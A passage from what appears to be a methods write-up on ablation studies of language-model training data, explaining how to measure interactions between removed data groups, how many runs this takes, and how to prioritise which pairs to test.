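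It also helps to report results for more than one partition, with each group's size beside its effect. If removing all the science text has an effect but removing any single website doesn't, the science sites are probably substitutes for one another. If removing a source has no effect but removing individual topics within it does, the topics' effects probably cancel out.

Removing groups jointly tests for substitutes directly. Let $\ell(G)$ be the number of points a model loses when the analyst removes $G$. The interaction between groups $A$ and $B$ is

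$$\ell(A\text{ and }B)-\ell(A)-\ell(B).$$

The interaction between groups $A$ and $B$ is positive if they are substitutes and negative if they are useful only together. Measuring it takes four sets of runs (with everything, without $A$, without $B$ and without both). Each set needs twice as many runs as it would in an ordinary removal experiment to detect an effect of the same size, because the noise from all four sets adds up.

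Testing every pair quickly becomes impractical. There are 276 pairs of WebOrganizer topics but 165,600 pairs among the 576 groups. An analyst can start with pairs that share an owner, a subject or many identical passages, since these are the most likely substitutes. The analyst can also remove a large group first and divide it only if the model gets noticeably worse. This saves many runs but can miss members whose effects cancel out, so it is worth dividing a few groups that seem to have no effect.
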